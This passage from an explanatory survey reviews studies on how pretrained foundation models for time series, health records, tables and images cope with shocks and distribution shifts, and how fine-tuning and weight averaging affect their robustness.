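In every test, the values to forecast came from the original, undisturbed series. An input with a regime switch ended in the new regime, but the forecast scored as correct was a return to the old one. Zhao and colleagues give the example of an electricity grid that enters emergency operation. In a real emergency, the next readings would follow the new regime, yet the benchmark would count a model that predicted this as having failed. The benchmark measures resistance to false changes and provides no evidence about how quickly a model recovers from real ones.

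Most of the foundation models' error seems to come from following a false input. The rule that repeats the last value also failed badly, although it has no pretraining and catches up with a real jump after one observation. At the mildest severity, its squared error was 12.2, almost the same as TimesFM's 12.3 and Moirai's 12.5. At the highest severity, the three foundation models did 13–26% worse than the rule. Zhao and colleagues suggest that foundation models fail because their strong learned assumptions amplify the error, but this can explain only a small part of it.

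The ratios also exaggerate the differences between models. On corrupted inputs, TimesFM's average error was 26% higher than the last-value rule's, but its ratio was five times as high because it had been much more accurate on clean inputs. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this problem and report the absolute increase in error as well, which was still largest for the three foundation models. However, Moirai ranked tenth of the 21 models by median percentage increase, and iTransformer, a task-specific network, ranked worst.

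The success of the LSTM and GRU is less impressive than it looks, because a model that ignored its input and always forecast the long-run average would have a perfect ratio of 1. These two networks do use their input, but their internal state can take only values between −1 and 1, which limits how far any input can move the forecast. This limit would probably also stop them from following a real jump of this size. The jumps were so large that, if the data were standardised, as is usual for these data sets, the last-value rule was typically off by about 11 standard deviations.

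The two networks also had information that the foundation models lacked. They had trained on clean data from the same series, so their weights reflected its normal range, while a zero-shot model had only the corrupted input. ARIMA was in the same position, because Zhao and colleagues fitted it to each corrupted input. A zero-shot model has no fitted weights to go stale, but for the same reason it has no memory of what is normal for the series. (Many recent task-specific networks, including iTransformer, give up much of this memory by rescaling each input to a standard level and spread.)

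### Real breaks in newly generated series

*Foundation or Formula* (Ebrahim and El-Kotory, 2026) tested the opposite case, in which the new level lasts. The researchers compared TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026, with classical methods on 7,200 series they had generated. The model cannot have trained on these series, but its pretraining data include other artificial series, which may contain similar jumps.

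In one of the nine types of series, a slowly drifting level jumps by ten times the standard deviation of the noise 70% of the way through the history. Each method then forecasts the next 12 values. The table gives the mean absolute scaled error over 200 series of each length.

| Length of history | Observations since the jump | TimesFM-3 | AutoETS | AutoARIMA | Repeat the last value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
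| 24 | about 7 | 0.807 | 0.766 | 0.802 | 0.801 |
| 48 | about 14 | 0.825 | 0.869 | 0.925 | 0.947 |
| 96 | about 29 | 0.865 | 0.905 | 0.920 | 1.006 |
| 200 | 60 | 0.844 | 0.825 | 0.833 | 0.934 |

TimesFM-3 and AutoETS, the best classical method here, were nearly tied. TimesFM-3 was 4–5% better at the two middle lengths and 2–5% worse at the other two. Differences this small are hard to distinguish from chance with 200 series. TimesFM-3 did not have the large early lead that supporters of pretraining expect in the first row, where only about seven observations came from the new level.

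The rows do not form a recovery curve, because the length of the history changes along with the time since the jump. The scale used for the errors also changes, because it is the average change from one observation to the next, including the jump. I estimate from the stated parameters that the jump raises this scale by about a third in the shortest series but only about 4% in the longest.

TimesFM-3's advantage was clearer in its estimates of uncertainty. A range meant to contain 80% of future values contained 83–89% of them for TimesFM-3 and 97% or more for every classical method. The classical ranges were about twice as wide because the jump inflated those methods' estimates of the noise in the series. A classical method fitted only to data after the jump would avoid this problem, but Ebrahim and El-Kotory did not test one.

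Other versions of the test varied the jump's size, direction and position. TimesFM-3 did slightly better relative to AutoARIMA when the jump came later in the history, leaving fewer observations from the new level. Supporters of pretraining predict an effect in this direction, but it was only about 3% for each standard deviation in the jump's position, with a 95% interval from almost zero to 5%.

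Another version of the simulation tested false signals by giving each past observation a 3% chance of being shifted by four to six standard deviations. The values to forecast stayed clean. Across all nine types of series, TimesFM-3 coped with the false readings at least as well as the classical methods. It significantly beat them in 101 comparisons and lost 27, compared with 93 wins and 29 losses without the false readings. So the same model could follow a lasting jump and largely ignore isolated errors. Isolated errors are much easier to recognise than the false regimes in TS-Fault, because normal readings follow them.

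On real data, TimesFM-3 sometimes lost accuracy by projecting recent changes too far. Across 101 US economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, its average scaled error was 0.607, against 0.540 for AutoARIMA, though the difference was not statistically significant. A few series accounted for much of the gap, including short-term interest rates, which the model projected to keep falling far beyond what happened after the 2024 cuts.

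### Regimes that alternate on a schedule

*Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes, 2026) tests whether models can continue a pattern of breaks. The test series alternately rise and fall by about 1 per step, changing direction after a fixed number of steps. Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 received 200 steps and forecast the next 200. Chronos-2 continued the zigzag when each rise or fall lasted up to 25 steps, but failed at 50 or more. TimesFM-2.5 began to fail at 25.

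Longer regimes also leave fewer reversals in the input, and Jander and colleagues note that they cannot separate the effect of regime length from that of the number of reversals. With regimes of 100 steps, the input contains only one reversal and nothing to show whether or when another will follow, so a model cannot be faulted for missing the next one. With regimes of 25 steps, the input contains seven evenly spaced reversals, so TimesFM-2.5's failure there is stronger evidence of a weakness.

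The length of the cycle alone does not seem to explain the difficulty. Regimes of 50 steps form a zigzag that repeats every 100 steps, and both models correctly continued a smooth wave with the same period. The zigzag's sharp corners may be harder, or its test may have been stricter, since it checked for exact turning points while the wave test checked only for the dominant frequency.

The experiment tests whether a model can anticipate scheduled reversals, which is closer to forecasting a seasonal pattern than to recovering from a surprise. But it shows one way a model can fail after a shock. A model that misses a repeating pattern of reversals will treat the latest regime as permanent or forecast the next reversal at the wrong time.

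Jander and colleagues also report that both models overestimate persistence, the tendency of values to stay near their recent level, but the evidence for this is weaker. In one test, each value equals a fraction of the previous one plus noise. The best forecast of such a series soon flattens out at the series' average, and both models produced roughly that. Persistence measured on a nearly flat forecast mostly reflects its small fluctuations.

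### Studies that count the steps to recovery

Dai and colleagues proposed the time-to-recovery formula in February 2026, but no published benchmark appears to have adopted it since. Two studies from later that year measured recovery with similar definitions.

*MACTS-EM* (Shahi and Yousefi, 2026) presents a system that combines four small forecasters. After a shift, the paper counts the steps until a model's error returns to within 10% of its earlier level. The comparison includes Chronos and task-specific models.

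| Model | Level shift | Trend change | Higher volatility | Pattern change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 12.3 | 15.8 | 9.7 | 17.4 |
| N-BEATS | 8.5 | 12.1 | 6.8 | 13.7 |
| TimeMixer | 6.1 | 9.3 | 4.7 | 10.8 |
| Chronos | 5.8 | 8.7 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| MACTS-EM | 4.7 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 8.3 |

At face value, the results show that Chronos recovered about twice as fast as ARIMA but only slightly faster than TimeMixer, a recent task-specific network. MACTS-EM recovered fastest, but its training included artificial shifts of the same kinds as those in the test.

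The figures are hard to trust. Shahi and Yousefi do not report how large the shifts were, how many they used, or whether they refitted the task-specific models afterwards. An ARIMA model is a weak baseline if it is not refitted. The volatility column is also puzzling. Errors cannot return to their old level while a series stays noisier, so an average recovery in four or five steps suggests that the noise soon died down. All nine models in the full comparison also rank in the same order for every kind of shift, whereas in the *SynForecast* test the ranking changed with how long ago the jump occurred.

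*EpiEvolve* (2026) measures recovery from real shocks, the arrival of new COVID-19 variants, in a system that forecasts whether hospital admissions will rise or fall and learns from its earlier forecasts. Recovery lag is the number of weeks until the system's accuracy first reaches its own later average under the new variant. This accounts for variants that are harder to forecast, but it sets a low target for a system that stays inaccurate. Across four changes of variant, the system recovered faster than a version that never updated, whose accuracy collapsed when the BA.5 variant arrived and stayed low throughout the period of a later variant, BQ.1. The comparison tests the value of updating, not of broad pretraining.

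### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests both pretrained models and regularly refitted task-specific models on matched real and false breaks. The software library that Sprangers and colleagues built for *SynForecast* could supply part of such a test, because it can add both temporary faults and lasting jumps to the same artificial series.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Zhang, Xiang et al., 2026) scores how well models respond to real changes. The method strengthens a pattern in a real series, such as its trend, and compares the change in a model's forecast with the change in the true future. A perfect response scores 0, and no response scores 1. If the true future rises by 20 and the forecast rises by 15, the score is 0.25. If the forecast instead falls by 10, the score is 1.5, which is worse than ignoring the change.

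This score is undefined for false changes because it divides by the change in the true future, which is zero in those cases. A test of false changes could instead measure how far the forecast moved. Zhang and colleagues also compared seven foundation models only with simple rules, such as repeating the last value, and not with fitted task-specific models.

A full experiment would start from an undisturbed series and make two altered copies. In one, the true level jumps and stays at its new value. In the other, the true level does not change, but the readings jump by the same amount for, say, ten steps and then return to normal. The experiment would score every forecast against the true values. The two inputs are identical during those ten steps, so the results would show how strongly each model follows a jump that may or may not be real. Results from after the false readings end would show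 how quickly each model's forecasts return to the true level.

Some pairs should also contain a clue to whether the change is real. A broken sensor might repeat the same value, or a second series, such as the shop's takings, might stay the same while the visitor count jumps. A model that recognises the clue can do well on both copies. Pretraining has the most to offer here, since a model trained on data from many broken sensors may have learned what such faults look like.

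The comparison would need several safeguards:

- The specialists should include exponential smoothing, the last-value rule, a small neural network and a method that averages over possible change points. The fitted ones should be refitted after every observation.
- Every model should get the same history and the same additional series. TS-Fault gave its trained networks clean data that the zero-shot models never received.
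- One network design should appear both pretrained and trained from scratch, so that a difference in results reflects the pretraining and not the design.
- The jumps should range from about one standard deviation of the noise to ten. A jump of ten is so obvious that it tests adaptation but hardly tests detection.
- The models should forecast after every observation, for perhaps 60 steps after the change, and all should have to reach the same error threshold to count as recovered.

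The experiment would also need many series. With 200 series per setting, Ebrahim and El-Kotory could reliably detect only differences of about 6% or more between TimesFM-3 and AutoARIMA. Detecting a 2% difference would take about 1,800 series, nine times as many.

A comparison should report results for real and false breaks separately, along with the number of false breaks per real break at which the ranking of two models reverses. If a pretrained model had a lower error soon after real breaks but its forecasts also moved further after false ones, it might only be more reactive, and shortening a task-specific model's window could achieve the same. A lower error after real breaks with no greater movement after false ones would be evidence that pretraining itself helps.

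## How much new data a task-specific model needs to catch up

The closest evidence on how long a pretrained model's lead lasts comes from tests that vary the amount of training data. Most of these tests contain no shock, so they leave out the pre-shock records that may make a model's later predictions worse. A lead on small samples shows that pretraining can make up for missing data, but not that a pretrained model can disregard outdated data.

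### Thirty forecasting data sets

*When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, by Tan Jerome and Simon, looks for the crossing point that the earlier formula predicts. It compares four classical methods with six zero-shot models from the Chronos, Moirai and Lag-Llama families on 30 public data sets. The classical methods are seasonal naive, exponential smoothing, ARIMA and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. Tan Jerome and Simon trained each of these on the latest 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the training data. The break-even point is the smallest training size at which the best classical method matches or beats the best foundation model.

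Foundation models stayed ahead at every training-set size on 16 data sets. On six others, a classical method was ahead with at most 5% of the data. On the remaining eight, a classical method needed at least 20% to get ahead. The table gives mean absolute scaled errors for some of the data sets.

| Data set | Training observations | Best foundation model | Best classical method, all data | Break-even point |
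|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian electricity demand | 138,441 | 0.337 | 0.740 | none |
| M4 competition, hourly | 420 | 0.738 | 0.996 | none |
| US economic series | 436 | 0.638 | 0.594 | 21 |
| Exchange rates | 4,552 | 1.742 | 1.615 | 91 |
| COVID-19 deaths | 127 | 1.381 | 1.316 | 25 |
| Hospital records | 50 | 1.218 | 0.831 | 25 |
| Rideshare | 197 | 0.326 | 0.288 | 197 |
| Sunspots | 44,354 | 0.661 | 0.683 | 22,177 |

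Only four of the 14 data sets with a break-even point show a foundation model leading first and losing its lead later. On the other ten, including COVID-19 deaths, a classical method was already ahead at the smallest size Tan Jerome and Simon could fit. They fitted a classical method only if it had at least 15 observations, or one full seasonal cycle if that was longer. On two of the four, sunspots and the M4 daily series, the foundation model was ahead again once the classical methods had all the data. On a third, the final margin was 1.5%. Rideshare is the one clear case in which more data erased a lead.

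The larger break-even figures also overstate how much data a classical method needs. Exponential smoothing and ARIMA used at most the latest 200 training observations, so on long series they gave the same forecasts at every training size. The break-even point for a set of wind farm records is 6,324 observations only because that was the smallest training size tested, 2% of the data.

The design favours the foundation models in another respect. Every model received as much of the history before the test period as its input limit allowed, and only the classical methods' training data varied. A Chronos model could therefore use up to 2,048 recent values when a classical method had trained on 91. Tan Jerome and Simon acknowledge that their comparison measures the combined effect of pretraining and a full context. After a shock, by contrast, both kinds of model would have equally few observations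 from the new regime. Leakage may also have helped the foundation models, since few public data sets are absent from every model's training data.

Classical methods caught up soonest on the least noisy series. The team had expected the opposite, because they thought pretraining would have little to transfer to noisy series. Their noise ratio divides the standard deviation of the changes between observations by that of the series itself. The median ratio was 0.05 where classical methods won early, 0.25 where foundation models stayed ahead and 0.44 where classical methods won late. This agrees with the earlier formula, in which more noise makes a pretrained model's lead last longer. A simpler explanation is that a smooth series changes little from one step to the next, so a rule with almost nothing to estimate already forecasts it well.

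### The threshold of 700 observations

Tan Jerome and Simon recommend a zero-shot model for any series with fewer than 700 training observations and at least slight seasonality. Ten of their data sets meet both conditions. With less than 20% of the history, no classical method matched the best foundation model on any of the ten, but on six of them this was because there was too little data to fit a classical method at all. With the full history, classical methods were ahead on four of the ten.

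The threshold of 700 observations is only a rough guide. No series had a length between 579 and 4,383 training observations, so any threshold in that gap would fit the results equally well. Seasonality also matters, because a classical method won with only 21 observations on the US economic series, which had almost no seasonality. A shop that records daily sales would take almost two years to collect 700 observations after a lockdown began, but the rule would apply only if its sales still followed a weekly cycle.

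Outside this group, simple properties of a series did not predict which kind of model would win. A classifier that used length, seasonality, noise and autocorrelation was right 40% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing that foundation models would stay ahead. Tan Jerome and Simon therefore suggest a pilot test on 5–10% of the data. Such a test is hard to run right after a shock, because judging the forecasts takes further observations from the new regime.

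Fine-tuning rarely helped. LoRA saves compute by keeping the pretrained weights fixed and training small additions to them. With all the training data, it reduced the error by a median of only 0.6%. Compared with zero-shot use, it was more than 5% better on three data sets and more than 5% worse on 11. It increased error most on short series. On the M4 weekly data, the best error rose from 0.509 to 0.772. Training all the weights beat zero-shot use on nine of the 30 data sets. With very little data, it sometimes failed badly. The largest Moirai model reached errors of 20 to 26 on the hospital series, where the best zero-shot error was 1.22.

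Tan Jerome and Simon used the same fine-tuning recipe for every data set and held back no validation data to decide when to stop training. A more careful procedure might do better, but their results are a reason for caution about fine-tuning on the first few weeks of data after a shock.

### Better-tuned opponents

The classical methods in that study used default settings, and tuning can make a large difference. Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, compared foundation models with carefully tuned task-specific ones on more than 50 tasks in genomics, satellite imaging and forecasting. (This is a different team from the one behind the autoregressive blindness bound.)

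For genomics and satellite images, they started from standard convolutional networks, which scan their input with small filters, and used an automatic search to choose the filters' size and spacing. For forecasting, they used plain autoregression, which predicts with a weighted sum of past values, and allowed up to 512 past values, whereas most automatic ARIMA software stops at about five.

| Field and measure | Standard task-specific model | Tuned task-specific model | Best foundation model |
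|---|---|---|---|
| Genomics, average score (higher is better) | 0.694 | 0.761 | 0.725 |
| Satellite images, average score (higher is better) | 73.97 | 77.85 | 78.80 |
| Forecasting, average error (lower is better) | 0.896 | 0.551 | 0.538 |

The standard models are a wide residual network in the first two rows and automatic ARIMA in the third. Pretraining looks valuable in all three fields when compared with these models. Tuning the task-specific models removes most of that advantage in two fields and reverses it in genomics. The tuned forecaster has at most 513 parameters, while the best forecasting foundation model has 5 million.

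These are average scores on ordinary benchmarks. The results with a fifth of the training data are more relevant to a shock. With that much data, one foundation model beat the tuned models in satellite imaging, and one did so in forecasting. In genomics, a tuned network beat all three leading foundation models when trained on the full data, but two of them beat it with a fifth. The theory of a shrinking lead predicts this reversal, which is a clearer example than most of those in the 30 forecasting data sets.

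Xu and colleagues also compared the two approaches on equal data by training an autoregression only on the 512 values that a zero-shot model received as input. At shorter horizons, it was competitive with every foundation model they compared except Toto, which was not publicly available at the time. A few hundred observations from a single regime were therefore enough for a linear model to compete with most 2024 foundation models at those horizons. Foundation models have since improved, so a linear model may now need more data. A shop that records sales daily would need about 17 months to collect 512 observations.

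### A smaller drop or a higher starting level

A pretrained model's lead after a shift equals its lead before the shift plus however much less accuracy it lost than the task-specific model. Only the second part is evidence of robustness.

In *nnFoundation*, Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on 2.1 million CT, MRI and PET volumes, then fine-tuned them to outline organs and diseased tissue in one data set and tested them on another with different hospitals, scanners and patients. The table gives averages over seven such pairs of data sets. The Dice score measures the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, and 100 is a perfect match.

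| Convolutional model | Dice, original conditions | Dice, new conditions | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 84.4 | 74.9 | 88.8% |
| Trained from scratch | about 80.5 | 70.4 | 87.4% |

The figure of 80.5 is calculated from the other two in its row. The pretrained model led by 4.5 points in the new conditions, but it already led by about 3.9 before the shift. Its smaller drop added only about 0.6. Harsy and colleagues correctly describe the result as a gain in both accuracy and robustness, but most of the gain is in accuracy.

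In their other results, pretraining did not always help. With ten training scans per task, it raised the Dice score by an average of 3 points. But none of the earlier foundation models in their comparison outlined scans better than nnU-Net, a network that adapts its design to each data set and trains from scratch. Pretraining also made their own convolutional model worse at classifying whole scans.

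The difference in how much performance drops is larger in hospital records. Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023), in *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, pretrained a network on Stanford patients' records from 2009–2012 to predict each patient's medical codes for the next day. They then froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its output for each of four outcomes. The comparison model was a logistic regression on counts of diagnoses, drugs and tests from the same years. They tested both models, without updating them, on patients admitted up to 2021.

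For outcomes where accuracy clearly declined, the ROC AUC fell by an average of 3% for the pretrained model and 7% for the regression after five to nine years. The pretrained model declined less when predicting stays of a week or more and admissions to intensive care. It declined more when predicting readmission within 30 days, by 7.3% compared with 4.4% for the regression. Guo and colleagues note that the pretrained model's advantage was larger in absolute accuracy than in the size of the drop. They think clinicians probably care more about absolute accuracy, while people who decide whether to buy a model may care more about whether it maintains the promised accuracy.

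The study measures how slowly two models' performance declines, so it doesn't show how soon either would recover. Nobody refitted the regression, so it is a weak baseline in the later years. The test years include the start of the pandemic, but the main results combine 2017 to 2021 into one period. The pretraining data covered many patients and conditions, but they came from the same hospital as the test patients.

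Foundation models for tables show the same link between accuracy before and after a shift. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on a new region, a new income group and a changed mix of outcomes. Models that did better on familiar data generally did better on shifted data, and the best ones were not especially resistant to the shift. The study included no task-specific model. Its comparison of models pretrained on real tables with those pretrained on artificial ones is unreliable because it counts TabPFN and TabFM as trained on real data, even though it describes the training data for both as including artificial tables.

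### Few labels at a new hospital

Moving a model to a new hospital is as abrupt a change as a shock, and researchers can control how much local data the model gets. In *A Multi-Center Study on the Adaptability of a Shared Foundation Model*, Guo, Fries and colleagues (2023) tested a model pretrained on 2.57 million Stanford patients on data from a children's hospital in Toronto and from MIMIC-IV, a collection of records from a Boston hospital. They gave it between 2 and 1,024 labelled patients for each of eight outcomes and compared it with a task-specific model, a tuned set of boosted decision trees.

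When both had the same small number of labels, the shared model's ROC AUC was on average 13% higher than that of the trees. After further pretraining on the new hospital's records, the shared model needed only 128 labelled patients, less than 1% of the local total, to match trees trained on all the local labels. Without this pretraining, it was not significantly better than the trees when both had all the labels.

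The figure of 128 doesn't include the unlabelled local records used for the extra pretraining, which came from up to 1.6 million patients in Toronto. A hospital in the first weeks of a pandemic doesn't have that many records from the pandemic itself. Guo and colleagues found that using 10% of the Toronto records, or 40% of the Boston ones, gave results similar to those of a local foundation model trained on all the local records. But 10% of the Toronto records still covers more than 100,000 patients.

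Collecting the labels can also take a long time when the outcome is rare, because half of the 128 patients must have had it. In the Toronto data, 16.1% of patients stayed at least a week and 0.6% died in hospital. At the rate patients entered the study, it would take about 18 days to collect 64 long stays and about 17 months to collect 64 deaths.

In *Foundation models for electronic health records*, Burkhart, Ramadan and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing a real shock. They pretrained a model on the Boston records, which end in 2019, and applied it to patients admitted in Chicago from March 2020 onwards. The Chicago data came from both a different hospital and the pandemic, so the two effects cannot be separated. The table gives the ROC AUC for four outcomes after the first day in hospital.

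| Model and test data | Death | Stay over 7 days | Intensive care | Ventilator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned in Boston, tested in Boston | 0.910 | 0.789 | 0.795 | 0.867 |
| Frozen, with a classifier from Boston, tested in Chicago | 0.878 | 0.651 | 0.529 | 0.610 |
| Fine-tuned in Boston, tested in Chicago | 0.914 | 0.750 | 0.615 | 0.675 |
| Fine-tuned in Boston, then in Chicago, tested in Chicago | 0.892 | 0.727 | 0.766 | 0.808 |

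The initial drop in performance depended heavily on the outcome being predicted. Predictions of death barely worsened, perhaps because death looks much the same in any hospital's records. The frozen model's predictions of intensive care admission fell almost to chance. Admission depends on local rules and free beds, and both changed in the pandemic. This is probably concept shift, since pretraining on millions of past events could not teach the model the new rules.

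Fine-tuning on the first 5% of Chicago patients recovered more than four fifths of the accuracy the fine-tuned model had lost in predicting intensive care, and more than two thirds for ventilators. It slightly lowered accuracy for death and long stays, where the Boston version had already performed well. A hospital would therefore do better to update only some of its models.

Burkhart and colleagues grouped patients by their first admission and included all their later stays. The 5% of patients first admitted between 1 March and 5 April 2020 supplied almost 11% of the hospital stays, some of which probably came from much later in the pandemic, so the result does not establish recovery within five weeks. The study also did not include a task-specific model for comparison. Boosted trees trained on the same 6,997 Chicago stays might have done as well on intensive care, where training on the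 Boston data helped so little.

### Few images from before the shift

In a related 2023 study of images, *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on small sets of labelled images and tested them on images from a different distribution. No model was the most robust to every shift. CLIP, pretrained on about 400 million captioned images, was best on drawings and other variants of ImageNet. On tissue slides from a new hospital it averaged 77.3%, while DINO, pretrained on ImageNet alone, reached 85.1% with a smaller network. CLIP was also slightly behind on pictures from new wildlife cameras.

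More pretraining data therefore did not guarantee a better start. Every model in the main comparison was pretrained, so the results cannot show how long a model trained from scratch would need to catch up. The few labelled images also came from before the shift, whereas after a shock the new data are scarce.

### Tables whose rows arrive over time

Many practical predictions, such as whether a payment is fraudulent, use tables in which new rows keep arriving. Boosted trees were long the default for such data. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), the technical report on the latest TabPFN, foundation models have overtaken boosted trees on small and medium-sized standard benchmarks. Most of those benchmarks mix old and new rows at random, which hides any change over time.

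*Beyond IID* (2026), co-written by staff of the company behind TabPFN, benchmarks models on 142 data sets. On some of these, models are tested only on rows later than the training data, and there foundation models were competitive with tuned trees and neural networks up to 100,000 training rows. Foundation models were clearly ahead on small tables without a time order, but they fell behind on very large tables and on tasks where the test rows came from a group absent from training, such as a new hospital or country. The weakness on new groups matters for shocks because a new group is an abrupt change, whereas later rows often differ only slightly from earlier ones. Each training set in the time-ordered tests held at least half of the data, so these tests measure average accuracy on later data when models have plenty of history.

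Comparisons in Loza and colleagues' field have only more recently included refitting. *StreamTab* (2026) uses TabPFN to predict new links in networks that change over time, such as trade between countries. It gives the frozen model a regularly refreshed set of 8,192 labelled examples as context, and refits two kinds of boosted trees on the same examples at every refresh. Few other studies ensure that both sides have the same amount of data and that it is equally recent.

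TabPFN beat both kinds of trees in 15 of 18 comparisons on six data sets. Its lead depended on how the researchers chose the false links that a model had to reject. When the false links had existed in the past, the three methods scored within 0.57 percentage points of each other on every data set. The lead was largest when the false links had not appeared in the training period. This fits the idea that pretraining helps most when the task's own past data is least useful. But the scores are averages over whole test periods, so the lead in the first refreshes after a sudden change could be much larger or smaller.

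## Whether retraining after a shift keeps the advantage

StreamTab kept TabPFN current by refreshing the examples in its context, without changing its weights. Fine-tuning on post-shock data can fit the model more closely to the new regime, but it can also damage what the model learned in pretraining, including knowledge it will need when conditions change again.

### How fine-tuning distorts features

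The lower layers of a network turn raw inputs into features, and an output layer combines the features into a prediction. Pretraining supplies the lower layers, but a new task often needs a new output layer, which starts with random or zero weights. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) showed in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* how fine-tuning with this untrained layer can distort the features below it.

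A two-layer linear model is enough to produce the effect. Suppose the shop earns 2 from each visitor and 2 from each online order, and the network has a single feature. Its forecast is

v · (b₁ · visitors + b₂ · orders).

Pretraining has correctly taught the network that visitors and orders count equally, so b₁ = b₂ = 1, and the output weight v only has to reach 2. But the online shop is down in the first weeks after a shock, so the new data contain no orders. If e is the forecast error and η the step size, each training step adds

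- η · e · b₁ · visitors to v
- η · e · v · visitors to b₁
- η · e · v · orders to b₂.

Since orders are always zero, b₂ stays at 1. If v starts at 0, v and b₁ grow together, and with small steps b₁² − v² keeps its initial value of 1. Training ends when v · b₁ = 2, at v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60, and the forecast for visitors is then exact. But when the online shop reopens, the model predicts only 1.25 from each order, although its features were perfect before fine-tuning.

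Training the output layer first solves this problem. With b₁ and b₂ held at 1, v rises to 2 and the error falls to zero, so fine-tuning all the weights afterwards leaves them unchanged.

In the theory of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, weights that training on the task's data leaves unchanged preserve what the model learned in pretraining. Here b₂ is also unchanged, but it no longer matches an output weight fitted to the altered b₁.

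Kumar and colleagues prove a more general version. If the pretrained features are perfect, training only the output layer gives zero error even on unfamiliar inputs. Full fine-tuning from a random output layer has a positive error on those inputs throughout training, so stopping early doesn't solve the problem. The proof assumes that the same features remain useful after the shift, which may not be true in a shock.

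They also tested real networks on ten image shifts, such as from sketches to photographs or from North American satellite images to African and European ones. The table shows average accuracy.

| What they trained | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| All layers at once | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Output layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Output layer first, then all layers | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Training all layers at once beat training only the output layer on two of the ten shifts, both of which used test images collected to closely resemble the originals. It can also do better when the pretrained features are poor. The third method was best or nearly best on every shift, but on the familiar satellite images it scored 51.8%, while training all layers at once scored 56.5%.

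The measured distortion was much more even than in the theory. On one data set, ordinary fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images about 13% further than those of unfamiliar ones, whereas in the shop example the unfamiliar part does not move at all. Training the output layer first shrank both movements by a factor of about 17 or more. The benefit may come as much from smaller changes overall as from more even ones.

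The main risk for the shop comes when conditions change again. Retraining on data from the first weeks of a lockdown can improve the model's forecasts for the following weeks but make its forecasts for the reopening worse.

### Averaging old and new weights

Another remedy keeps a copy of the model from before fine-tuning. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, average each weight of the fine-tuned model with the same weight in the original:

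new weight = (1 − α) · original + α · fine-tuned.

Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces a useless one. Averaging the original and fine-tuned models works because the fine-tuned model started from the original, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between their weights. Researchers don't yet know why it stays high.

With α = 0.5, the averaged model beat the fine-tuned one on six shifts by 1.7 to 23.2 percentage points. The shifts included satellite images from new regions, wildlife cameras and small changes between video frames. Averaging lowered accuracy on the fine-tuning task by at most 0.3 points. It also makes the choice of training settings matter less. Wortsman and colleagues found that small changes in those settings could greatly affect accuracy on shifted data, and that the best settings could not be identified from accuracy on the fine-tuning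 task, which is often all an owner can measure after a shock.

But averaging retains old knowledge that may no longer be true. In the shop example, takings used to fall by 0.5 for each fewer car on the road and now rise by 0.5. Averaging the old and new weights cancels the effect of traffic, so on a day with 400 fewer cars, the averaged model forecasts normal takings, which is 200 too low. A model fully fitted to the new relation would be right. Averaging protects against forgetting, but it can slow recovery under concept shift.

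### When more pretraining means a larger loss

If fine-tuning can destroy pretrained knowledge, a model with more of that knowledge can lose more. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called ImageNet-RIB to test this. It contains eight collections of unusual ImageNet-type images, including drawings, cartoons and blurred photographs. They fine-tuned each model on one collection, tested it on the other seven, and repeated this for all eight.

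The table shows average accuracy for four vision transformers of the same size. ImageNet-1K has about a million images, ImageNet-21K has 14 million, and LAION-2B has two billion. The OpenAI model is CLIP, which was trained on 400 million images. The figures after fine-tuning are the starting accuracy plus the reported average change. In the standard setting, the team used SGD, a basic training method, with a learning rate of 0.001. In the gentler setting, they used AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight, with a learning rate of 0.00001.

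| Pretraining data | Before fine-tuning | After, standard setting | After, gentler setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 42.7% | 44.0% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet-21K | 57.8% | 52.3% | 55.6% |
| OpenAI | 60.6% | 22.6% | 54.9% |
| LAION-2B | 61.5% | 23.4% | 56.7% |

The standard fine-tuning setting reverses the ranking, leaving the two models with the most pretraining data far behind one pretrained on a million images. In the gentler setting, those two models still lose the most accuracy, but the LAION-2B model finishes about a point ahead of the ImageNet-21K model. The LAION-2B model also fits its fine-tuning data almost perfectly, so the gentler setting did not help merely by making it learn less. The size of the collapse therefore depends heavily on how the owner fine-tunes the model, and the benchmark does not show that a smaller pretraining set is the better choice. Lowering the learning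 rate under SGD mostly delayed the collapse.

An untrained output layer cannot be the cause here, because all four models already had one trained on ImageNet. Consistent with this, training the output layer first reduced the LAION-2B model's loss only from 38.1 points to 37.1. Training only the output layer limited the loss to 2.0 points, though it usually fitted the new data less well. Averaging the old and new weights equally still left a loss of 21.6 points. Giving the original weights 90% of the average reduced the loss to 2.4 points, but Hwang and colleagues chose that ratio by looking at the test results, which someone facing a real shock could not do.

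The amount of pretraining data seems to matter within one family of models. Smaller CLIP models, used without the extra ImageNet training, lost 7.3 points when pretrained on 100 million images, 23.8 on 400 million and 33.0 on two billion. Models trained on labelled images did not collapse, so the method of pretraining may matter too, but none of them had nearly as much data.

When Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned the LAION-2B model on a few ImageNet photographs per class, its accuracy fell even on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but it recovered as they added more training photographs. Fine-tuning may therefore be riskiest when only the first small batch of data after a shock is available, at least for models of this kind.

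### The same effect in language models

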